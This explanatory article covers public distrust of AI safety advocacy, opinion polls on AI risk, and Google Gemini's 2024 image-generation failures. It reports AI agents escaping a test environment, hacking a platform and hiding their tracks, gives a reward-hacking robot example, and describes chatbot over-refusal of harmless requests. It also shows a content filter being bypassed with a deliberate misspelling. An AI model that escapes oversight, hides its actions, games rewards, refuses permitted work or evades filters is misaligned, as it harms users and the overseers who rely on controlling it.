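# Public distrust of AI safety advocacy, and the charges of fearmongering and censorship

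## What does "AI safety" mean, and who uses the phrase?

AI safety is the effort to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers, companies, charities and governments all say they work on it, but they have different harms in mind. AI safety advocacy is public argument for measures against those harms, especially the severe ones, and it meets a good deal of distrust. Some critics think advocates frighten the public for gain. Others think "safety" is an excuse to control what people may say.

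Critics of AI safety are often talking about different things. Suppose a chatbot declines to tell a joke about a religion, citing its safety rules, and the user accuses the company of censorship. A different dispute involves warnings like that of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who resigned in September 2026 from Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude. He wrote that Anthropic and his previous employer OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. (Superintelligence is AI that outperforms humans at everything.) People who give such warnings get accused of fearmongering. President Trump, for example, has called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax", according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. People in both disputes would say they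 were arguing about AI safety, but whether the chatbot should have told the joke has no bearing on whether Coxon is right.

### Five meanings

At least five aims go under the name.

1. Keeping control of capable systems. The fear is that a system pursues something its makers did not intend and they cannot stop it. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment, hacked the software platform Hugging Face and tried to hide their tracks, as The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?* reports. At the far end of this worry lies existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.
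2. Preventing misuse. Here the system does exactly what the user wants, and the user wants to hurt people, for instance by getting working instructions for a biological weapon or help with a cyberattack.
3. Reliability. An app tells a forager that a poisonous mushroom is edible.
4. Bias and fairness. A program that screens job applicants marks some of them down for their skin colour or sex.
5. Limits on offensive or political content. The web page for OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, an image generator, has a section headed "A focus on safety", which lists a ban on "violent, adult, or political content".

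The public agrees less about the items toward the end of that list. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) says roughly that nobody wants AI to wipe out humankind, few people want it to hand out bioweapon recipes, and most people don't want it to discriminate. With offensive and political content, people disagree about what the harm is. Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, has campaigned to remove limits on what AI may say, and Axios pointed out that someone who fears censorship more than hate speech can call removing those limits "safety" too.

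The aims can also conflict, since stricter filtering of sexual content can make a model less fair. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, a technical document on a later image generator, women made up a disproportionate share of the pictures that the company's filters for sexual content removed from the training data. A model trained on the remaining pictures was biased against showing women. OpenAI loosened its broad filters and used narrower ones instead, partly to reduce that bias.

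Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no consensus among specialists on what makes a research topic part of AI safety. In their account, even the technical term "safety evaluation" covers tests of whether a model produces hate speech and whether it gives instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

### How a chatbot comes to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training doesn't make it polite or careful. Developers add rules afterwards, mostly in three ways.

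The main method is training on preferred answers. For ChatGPT, OpenAI had people rank several possible replies to the same message. It used the rankings to train a second model that scores replies, then adjusted the chatbot over many rounds toward replies that score well. If the rankers prefer a polite refusal to a helpful answer for some kind of request, the chatbot learns to refuse such requests. It learns an imprecise tendency rather than a list of banned subjects, so it can also refuse harmless requests, which is called over-refusal. OpenAI had a similar problem when it tried to stop ChatGPT from making things up. In a passage that VentureBeat quoted, the company admitted that a model trained to be more cautious declined questions it could have answered correctly.

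Developers also write hidden instructions, text that the model receives before the user's message and that the user normally never sees. They run filters as well, which are separate programs that check the request or the reply and block it if it looks like a forbidden type. OpenAI had such a filter in place when it launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and said it expected the filter to block some acceptable text and miss some forbidden text.

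People tend to call all of this "content moderation", meaning the rules and tools that determine what a service will publish, show or generate. AVID's *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 4* warns that this loose usage causes confusion, because a model's training can lead it to refuse a request with no filter involved. Users often can't tell which mechanism caused a refusal or who chose the rule.

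The same training methods can serve any of the five aims. The ranking exercise that teaches a model to withhold a nerve-agent recipe can also teach it to withhold a joke. Companies use it for both purposes, so someone who complains about the joke isn't simply confused about what "AI safety" means, and has reason to ask who decides how the method is used.

### How the meanings came to share a word

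The worry about losing control of AI is much older than today's AI companies. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces it to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that increasingly capable machines might dominate people. Accounts of the phrase's early use differ. Axios traces it to researchers in the mid-2010s who feared human extinction, while ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* says it used to refer to practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing.

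*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known early research paper, gives some support to both versions. It is about accidents, defined as "unintended and harmful behavior" arising from poor design. Its running example is an office-cleaning robot, which might switch off its own cameras if rewarded for seeing no mess, or knock over a vase if rewarded only for moving a box. Amodei and his colleagues knew of the arguments about superintelligence but thought dwelling on extreme scenarios led to needless speculation. They supported work on privacy, security and fairness but treated these as separate from accidents. Their definition did not include offensive speech. Dario Amodei, the first author, then worked at Google and now runs Anthropic, where he issues some of the industry's starkest warnings.

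In 2022 the word "safety" moved into product announcements. By May, OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (2022) was using "safety system" for the image generator's text filters. In July OpenAI announced a change that made DALL·E 2 produce a more varied set of people when a user asked for, say, a "firefighter" without giving race or sex. By OpenAI's count, users were twelve times as likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds. The same post listed "other steps to improve our safety systems", including a block on fake likenesses of politicians and more accurate content filters. OpenAI was now presenting fairness, misuse and content rules together, as one kind of work.

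ChatGPT brought the habit to a mass audience. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI's guidelines for the chatbot, dated July 2022, covered hate and the glorification of violence and had a section on "culture war" topics such as abortion and transgender rights. Under them, ChatGPT could argue for burning more fossil fuels but should not argue for genocide in its own voice. Google blurred the vocabulary further in 2024. After its Gemini chatbot drew historically inaccurate pictures of people, a manager described the repair as "part of the alignment process" in a statement printed by VentureBeat. Researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system's aims match human ones.

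The idea that AI could cause human extinction reached the front pages between those two events. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists them, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited scientists in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but Meta's leaders did not sign.

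According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), a preamble explained that the statement was brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion. Its one sentence did not say how extinction would come about, how likely it was or what anyone should do. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked the same day whether it was a marketing ploy. The press release issued with the warning quoted the center's director listing "misinformation" among the immediate risks of AI, a word that critics of content moderation already distrusted. In 2025 the British and American governments both dropped "safety" from the names of their AI institutes.

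### Who is in the dispute

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, both warn about the technology and sell it. They disagree about whether the industry should slow down. In September 2026 Amodei called on it to do so and to let independent evaluators work inside each company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued against an industry-wide slowdown.

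Researchers outside the companies are divided too. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger of AI. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, co-written by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI will matter about as much as the industrial revolution did, and rejects the argument that it threatens human extinction.

Campaign groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute want binding limits on AI development or an outright halt. Their protests have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates that one outside Anthropic's office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. The same article describes the wider field as deeply entangled with effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good and supplied much of the field's early money and talent. Supporters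 don't agree on what they are asking for. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) describes a picnic where one guest called safety "an engineering problem". A protest organiser told her he strongly disagreed and wanted advanced AI development to stop completely.

AI ethics scholars study harm that is already happening, such as biased hiring software, surveillance and the treatment of workers. Timnit Gebru, who once co-led Google's ethics team, is a prominent example. Some of them regard talk of extinction as a distraction, according to Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026). Those scholars criticize AI safety advocacy in the first sense on the list while practicing it in the fourth.

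Free-speech critics see the field as a successor to the teams that policed social media. The Foundation for Freedom Online, a campaign group, likens the field's rise to "the early growth of the censorship industry" in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026). Investors and officials who oppose regulation hold views close to theirs. They include David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI until March 2026, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose "Techno-Optimist Manifesto", quoted in Prospect, lists "trust and safety", "tech ethics" and "risk management" among the things to oppose. The split does not follow party lines, though. Steve Bannon, once Trump's strategist, and the socialist senator Bernie Sanders appeared at the same Washington conference in September 2026, and both called for tight restrictions on AI.

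### Three charges

Critics of AI safety advocacy say that its warnings are false or inflated, that the people giving them are serving themselves, and that the warnings are used to justify censorship. Sacks has made all three accusations. In May 2025 he said that losing control of AI and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about" but "hyped up to a level that there's simply no evidence for", and that an agenda lay behind the hype. By October he was accusing Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain, often by burdening smaller rivals. Both remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). In September 2026, Sacks's *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026) described the plan for evaluators inside AI companies as a new layer of "censorship and control".

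Coming from one speaker these sound like a single argument, but any of them can hold while the others fail.

AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* argues that a warning can be honest and still wrong. It criticizes commentators for treating the people raising the alarm as either prophets or con men and rarely considering that they might be "sincere but simply wrong".

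A warning about AI can be both self-serving and correct. A company that sells smoke alarms profits from fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Some of the people most convinced that AI is dangerous accuse Anthropic of this sort of profiteering, without concluding that the danger is made up. *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing*, a hostile account in The Dossier, reports that leading campaigners wrote a "MisAnthropic Statement" accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions.

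The censorship charge doesn't depend on the warnings about AI being insincere or false. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* grants that most of those who warn are sincere, but still accuses them of wanting to decide who may build AI and what values it may hold. Even if the warnings are true, a government that won the power to block dangerous models could abuse it by pressuring companies to suppress opinions it disliked. And a company that has never considered the risk of extinction may train its chatbot to refuse jokes simply because offensive ones bring bad publicity.

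The same goes for the replies. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) argues that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no stake in the industry are just as worried. If he is right, the charge of a corporate plot is much weaker. His argument leaves open whether AI is likely to kill anyone and what a chatbot should refuse to say.

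In practice, the first two charges support each other. Hardly anyone can inspect a frontier model, so most people have to rely on what others say it can do, and it is reasonable to discount claims from people who gain by being believed. That is a reason to look for evidence from people without a stake, such as the victim of a hack or an outside evaluator. Over-refusal is easier to check, since anyone with access to a chatbot can type in the joke request and read the reply.

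## How common is distrust of AI safety warnings, and where does it come from?

Most Americans distrust AI, and most distrust the people who run AI companies. Far fewer dismiss the warning that AI could do catastrophic harm. It is hard to say how many distrust the people who give such warnings, because pollsters have barely asked.

One person can hold some of these attitudes and not others, though headlines about an AI "backlash" often don't distinguish them. For example, a nurse who expects AI to make hospitals worse distrusts AI. If she also thinks OpenAI would cut corners to beat a rival, she distrusts a company. She might still believe a university researcher who warns that AI could escape human control. Or she might trust the researcher as honest and well informed but reject his warning because she thinks he is wrong about this.

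### Distrust of AI and of the companies

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, collected five American surveys with random samples. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap depends on the answers offered. When the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June 2026 how the growing use of AI in daily life made them feel, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% chose the middle answer. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on 3,270 adults polled in May, 39% said AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier. Another 9% said it does more good, and 52% said the two were equal. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked people whether AI does more harm or more good in their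 own daily lives, and 53% chose harm while 34% chose good.

Trust in AI companies is even lower. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", for a total of 74% with little or none. Only 3% had a lot. Gallup found that 27% trusted businesses to use AI responsibly, but its question covered any business that uses AI, such as a bank or a supermarket. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, taken online over four days to 20 September. It found that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, so these respondents presumably think the danger is real.

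Some people in the industry blame campaigners for this mood. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, complained in January 2026 about "doomers" spreading a negative story, according to Futurism's *AI CEOs Baffled by Hatred of Their Technology*. Pew's 2025 surveys give him little support. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed them with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. When Pew asked people worried about AI to name its main risks in their own words, the most common answer, given by 27%, was that it would erode human abilities and relationships. A fair number mentioned *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films that came out decades before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. Much of the public's unease about AI isn't about extinction, and the unease that is predates today's campaigners.

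### Belief in the warning

Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%), and 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac published this result and the one on company leaders separately, but the two groups must overlap. Out of every 100 respondents, 73 are concerned about human survival and 74 have little or no trust in company leaders. Even if all 27 who are not concerned distrust the leaders, the other 47 who distrust them must be concerned. Between 47% and 73% of respondents therefore hold both views, so distrust of AI companies doesn't show that people disbelieve the warnings.

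The 73% is a soft number, though. "Could potentially threaten" sets a low bar, and a person can be "somewhat concerned" about something she thinks very unlikely. Other pollsters set the bar higher and got smaller shares:

- The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports a survey that the firm Public First ran for Politico, covering 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. The remaining answers, in Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją*, were a very small risk (15%) and no risk (7%).
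- The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* covers an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll of 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI. More than twice as many, 73%, saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems.
- CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll of 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, found that most worried about AI models harming people by acting on their own.

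Roser warns against polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% did. If Public First used an open panel, its estimate that 17% of people consider doom nearly certain could be much too high.

At the other end, a fifth to a quarter of people seem to come close to rejecting the warning: 25% told Quinnipiac they were unconcerned, and 22% told Public First that the risk was very small or absent. Some of them may not think the warning is false, since people can be unconcerned about a danger because they feel nothing can be done about it.

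Large majorities also want action. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In the same poll, 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% called it a bad one, while CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* describes an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, in which 64% said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

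People can support AI regulation without believing the warnings. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) found that people backed safety policies whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe, and that messages relying on other people's warnings did not make the catastrophe seem plausible. The wording of a poll question also affects how much support it finds. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 59% preferred strict regulation and 25% preferred minimal regulation to promote innovation, a smaller margin than Quinnipiac's 86% to 9%.

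The belief may also not be strongly held. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, taken between 29 May and 3 June 2026. In the poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, while 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, leaving roughly 2% who thought it likely and ranked AI that high. Most of the 6% therefore had some other reason for putting AI near the top.

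"Don't care" overstates the poll result, since a voter can care about AI and still put rent and health care first. But people who really expected extinction in their lifetimes would surely mention it more often. Some of the 27% were probably agreeing with an idea they had heard but not thought much about. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical until people see the effects of AI in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. The poll predates September's warnings and resignations, so AI may rank higher now.

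### The missing question

The closest thing to a direct measure of whether people think the alarm is overdone comes from Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, a survey of 5,023 adults from 9 to 15 June 2025. It found that 21% thought AI had been made "a bigger deal" than it really is, 36% thought it had been made a smaller deal, and 36% thought people had described it about right. The summary that accompanies Wiblin's interview instead describes the 21% as people who feel AI is "being exaggerated", and those who chose "about right" as people content with media coverage.

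Pew's 21% figure doesn't measure the share of Americans who think AI's risks are exaggerated, and certainly not the share who think the people warning about them are insincere, because the question asked about AI without mentioning risk. People could answer "a bigger deal" because they find sales claims about productivity overblown or because they think talk of extinction is nonsense. Someone who expects AI to transform medicine and harm nobody could answer "a smaller deal" while rejecting every safety warning.

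Two long academic surveys don't measure distrust of AI safety warnings. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,320 adults interviewed between 16 June and 19 July, and on an earlier round in February and March. Its questions cover how much people use AI, what effect they expect it to have, whether they fear for their jobs and whether they want a data centre nearby. The most relevant question is on regulation, where 8% said the government had done too much and 68% said too little. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,519 adults conducted for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. Its tables cover how risky AI is, whether creating it is wrong and whether chatbots make things up. It mentions that trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differs by party,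 but gives no figures.

There is little direct evidence on whether the public trusts AI safety advocates. Quinnipiac's 74% figure is about executives, some of whom do give warnings, such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei. But these executives also promise cures and economic growth, and the poll doesn't show which of their statements respondents doubt. It also doesn't measure trust in academics, charities or protesters. A pollster could settle much of this by asking respondents whether they think people who warn that AI could cause human extinction believe what they are saying, and whether those people are right.

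### Party and country

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), a poll conducted from 18 to 21 September, shows the widest partisan gap on risk. The table includes this gap and the other polls' results.

| Poll (2026) | Answer | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June, in Roser | More concerned than excited about AI | 56% | 49% |
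| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | Government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
| Politico/Public First, September, in The Blaze | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 72% | 61% |
| YouGov, September | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% |
| AP-NORC, October, in Los Angeles Times | AI is developing too fast | about 75% | about 50% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, in The Pulse of NH | High risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% |

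(Public First sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, and its row adds up three answers.)

Worry about AI seems to predate the partisan gap. In the Wisconsin survey of October 2025, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans thought AI very or extremely risky for society. Pollsters found larger gaps in autumn 2026, but they asked different questions, so the results don't prove that the parties are moving apart, though it would not be surprising if they were. Even so, most Republicans in Annenberg's survey wanted more regulation, and more Trump voters in the Politico poll wanted to pause AI development (44%) than to carry on (40%).

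Figures from other countries measure attitudes to AI in general, not to safety warnings. *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that concern about AI is lower in many of the 24 other countries Pew has surveyed. A September 2026 commentary in IPS Journal describes people in South Korea, India, Nigeria and Sweden as far more excited about AI than Americans and links this to trust in government. In the 2026 Edelman Trust Barometer, an international survey, at least half of respondents in each of those countries trusted their government to do what is right, compared with 39% of Americans. The evidence for the link is weak because it covers only four countries, which differ in many other ways.

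### How a listener comes to doubt a warning

Listeners who can't inspect a frontier model have to judge the speaker instead. They will mainly want to know whether he understands the subject, believes what he is saying, and shares their goals. If they doubt his competence, they will think he is honestly mistaken, but if they doubt his honesty, they will look for what he stands to gain.

People can doubt that a speaker shares their interests even when the speaker is expert and sincere, which makes this doubt easier to overlook. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his biggest concern about AI was losing his job to self-driving trucks. If a campaigner talked to him only about superintelligence, he might reasonably conclude that the campaign served other people's interests.

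AI companies' profit motive adds to doubts about whether their warnings are honest. Fast Company's *AI's got a brand problem. The CEOs aren't helping* reports that Anthropic announced in spring 2026 that its cybersecurity tool Mythos was too powerful for wide release. Sam Altman of OpenAI called this "fear-based marketing", so people who already suspected a sales trick now heard a rival executive say the same. Soon afterwards, OpenAI released its own security tool with restricted access.

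How much weight a reader should give a company's warning about its own model depends on how much more often the company would give it if the model were dangerous than if it were safe. Suppose she thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous, and then the company says it is. If the company would say so nine times in ten when it was true and three times in ten when it was false, she should raise her estimate to 25%. (Out of 100 such models, 10 are dangerous and 9 of those bring a warning. The other 90 are safe, and 27 of those bring one too. So 9 of the 36 warnings are true.) If the company would say so nine times in ten either way, because talk of danger helps sales, she should stay at 10%. A warning from someone who profits by it can be worthless as evidence, but that gives her no reason to go below 10%, as people do when they reason "they make money from saying this, so it's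 false."

Everyday use of chatbots can also make people distrust AI safety warnings. A chatbot might refuse, on safety grounds, to tell someone which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, even though she is asking so that she can avoid mixing them. After a few such refusals, she may take "AI safety" to mean a fussy company policy, and bring that impression to a news story about losing control of AI. Mistakes can have a similar effect, since people may find it hard to fear a program that gets dates wrong. In the Wisconsin survey, 53% had seen AI give a wrong answer that sounded real.

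This is a plausible account of what refusals do, but neither Annenberg nor Wisconsin asked about refusals. In Annenberg's summer survey, 29% of heavy users expected AI to have a negative effect on the country, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. That may just mean that people who like AI use it more. Even if using AI does make people fonder of it, irritation at refusals could still make them more contemptuous of safety.

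Warnings can also lose credibility when time passes and the disaster doesn't come. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 described how people might misuse the model to make bombs or dangerous chemicals. Three years later, Fast Company noted, OpenAI was emailing customers to suggest they use ChatGPT to write a kind text rescheduling a meeting. To many people, this makes the earlier warning look like a false alarm, though a model can be useful for both.

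Forecasts stated as probabilities are even easier to misread. Evan Hubinger, a scientist at Anthropic, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. If the true chance were 10%, humanity would still have a 90% chance of surviving the decade, and Hubinger would then look wrong even though he had been right about the odds. Listeners can also fairly complain that a forecast like this is almost impossible to prove wrong.

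Political loyalty can decide the question for people who don't want to weigh the warnings themselves. IPS Journal argues that citizens who lose trust in government often take their lead from the groups they identify with, as happened with vaccines during the Covid-19 pandemic. Trump has told Republicans that the warnings about AI are a "hoax". In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement approved of his handling of AI, against 49% of other Republicans. That fits the idea that people follow their leader, but MAGA supporters approve of most of what Trump does. In the same poll, 54% of Republicans said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, so a good many of them have not followed his lead.

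The parties are also poor guides on this subject because about half of Americans in that poll trusted neither to handle AI. Someone who trusts neither party may accept that AI is dangerous and still oppose a new regulator because she doesn't trust anyone who would run it.

### Genetically modified food and vaccines

People have distrusted new technology before, despite expert advice. About 88% of scientists surveyed by the American Association for the Advancement of Science regarded genetically modified food as safe, but IPS Journal reports that just 37% of Americans agreed in 2014 and 27% in 2020. The share of Americans who considered vaccination "extremely important" also fell, from 64% in 2001 to 40% in 2024.

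IPS Journal attributes the fall in confidence in vaccines mainly to declining trust in institutions and sources of information, and less to new scientific evidence. Most people can't evaluate a clinical trial, so they ask whether the people in charge are looking after them. Many vaccine sceptics think that drug companies put profit ahead of safety, that regulators serve the industry and that nobody reports side effects honestly. People make similar complaints about AI companies.

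Some evidence suggests that trust works in a similar way for AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulating AI, including outright bans on some systems, while people who trusted AI companies more were less likely to. The survey can't show that trust caused these opinions, but if it did, advocates of regulation would need the public to trust the government, which it mostly doesn't at the moment.

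The comparison fails because some AI companies warn that their own product could be catastrophic, whereas companies and most scientists said that vaccines and modified food were safe. People who distrusted those assurances became more afraid. Someone who distrusts the AI companies can conclude that they are inventing the danger, or that it is worse than they admit, so distrust could either reduce fear or increase it. Quinnipiac's overlap of at least 47% shows that distrust and fear often go together.

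The evidence is also different. Scientists largely agree that vaccines are safe and can point to results from very large numbers of people who have had them. AI researchers disagree about the risk of extinction, and no one can test it in a trial. Rejecting vaccines therefore means rejecting a great deal of data, while someone who doubts that AI will kill everyone is rejecting a forecast and may still trust every institution involved.

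## What went wrong with Google Gemini's image generator in 2024?

In February 2024 Google's chatbot Gemini drew Black and Asian soldiers in Nazi-era German uniforms, and it refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google had wanted the chatbot to show a variety of people but had not made an exception for historical images. The episode became a standard example of a company's fairness rules producing falsehoods, and a 2025 presidential order against "woke AI" cites it.

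The best explanation for the pictures is that Google applied a crude correction to a real bias and released it without enough testing. The refusals are harder to explain, because Gemini seems to have refused requests for white people more often than requests for anyone else.

### The sequence of events

Google added image generation to its chatbot in early February. On 8 February it renamed the chatbot from Bard to Gemini, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai calls inaccurate Gemini responses 'unacceptable,' promises fix* (2024).

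Complaints spread on Musk's social network X from about 20 February. A former Google engineer wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", as Morris reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (2024). The engineer had asked for images of "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman", and almost all the results showed women of colour. Other users posted images of American founders, popes and Vikings who weren't white, and a user who goes by John L. posted the images of German soldiers.

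Google admitted to "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" on Wednesday 21 February. On Thursday it stopped Gemini from making any pictures of people, and on Friday a senior vice president, Prabhakar Raghavan, apologised and gave the company's explanation in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024).

Most of the evidence consists of screenshots, which are hard to check. In *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity*, the Associated Press said it could not verify which prompts had produced the most widely shared pictures. VentureBeat reported that some users thought Google was correcting the tool while they were using it. Still, journalists reproduced the basic fault. In *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*, Robertson reported getting American founders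 who were nearly all white on 21 February, but a request for "a US senator from the 1800s" produced what appeared to be Black and Native American women. The first woman to serve in the Senate, who was white, did so in 1922.

Users also complained about refusals. Some asked for a "glamour shot" of a couple and changed only the ethnicity, according to Engadget's *Google pauses Gemini's ability to generate people after overcorrecting for diversity*. Gemini drew Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused to draw a white one. *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, a New York Times article reprinted in the Bangkok Post, describes the same pattern with Chinese and Black couples. Gemini cited a general rule against making images "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", which it had not applied to the other couples.

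But results varied a good deal. Popular Science's *Google pauses Gemini image tools after AI generates 'inaccuracies' in race* could not replicate some of the claims, and noted that other journalists had seen Gemini refuse requests for images of Black people as well as white people. Separate reports describe unequal treatment, so it was probably real, but nobody outside Google can say how often it happened.

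After the pause, critics turned to Gemini's written answers, as *The Gemini Incident Continues* recounts. Accounts differ on one answer about Elon Musk and Adolf Hitler. *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024) describes Gemini as equating the two men's influence on society. According to a letter from three Republican senators, published by Senator Lummis's office (2024), Gemini refused to say whether Musk "tweeting memes" or Hitler's atrocities had done more harm. The Press and Journal quotes the reply as "no right or wrong answer". Declining to rank the two men is different from calling them equal, but it is an absurd response to that question. The senators also complained that Gemini had refused to acknowledge Hamas's designation as a terrorist organisation.

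Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, addressed both the text and the pictures in a message to staff on 27 February. He wrote that some responses had "offended our users and shown bias", called this "completely unacceptable", and promised structural changes, better launch processes and more testing. Google confirmed that the internal message was genuine, but the three senators who wrote in June complained that the company had still made no public statement about the text answers. One of them was J.D. Vance, who later became vice president.

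Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, had hoped to restore Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people within a few weeks, according to PhoneArena's *Google's Gemini AI image tool will be up in no time*. Google took six months to begin restoring it, in late August 2024, starting with paying subscribers and using a newer image model.

The commercial damage did not last. A $90 billion sell-off in shares of Google's parent company followed the outcry (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*). By May 2026, Google claimed 900 million regular Gemini users, more than twice as many as a year earlier (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026, *How Google is starting to win the AI race*).

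### From a request to a picture

Gemini, a language model, sent requests to a separate model, Imagen 2, which drew the pictures. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* compares the chatbot to a manager who adds his own interpretation to an order before passing it on.

Prompt rewriting is the use of software to change a user's request before it reaches the model that produces the output. It often has nothing to do with politics. OpenAI explains in its document on the image generator DALL·E 3 that ChatGPT expands vague requests into detailed ones because this produces better pictures. ChatGPT also removes the names of public figures from requests.

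Here is what probably happened to John L.'s request.

1. He asked for a German soldier in 1943, and Gemini refused. Google has confirmed that it tuned the feature to avoid violent images, but not that it had a rule about Nazi-era soldiers. Engadget attributes the refusal to a content filter.
2. He asked again, deliberately misspelling the word as "Solidier", and the request went through. A filter that looks for particular words can miss a typo that a language model has no trouble with.
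3. Gemini wrote a description for Imagen 2. Outsiders infer that hidden instructions led it to add a mix of ethnicities, so that the description might have asked for "a Black German soldier in 1943" and "an Asian German soldier in 1943". (These wordings are invented, since nobody has published the real ones.) Google confirmed only that it had tuned Gemini to show "a range of people". It did not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts.
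4. Imagen 2 drew what the description asked for, and Gemini showed John L. the results.

The same request could produce different results on different devices. Robertson could not get a 1943 soldier from Gemini on a desktop computer, but a colleague using the mobile app got images of what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman.

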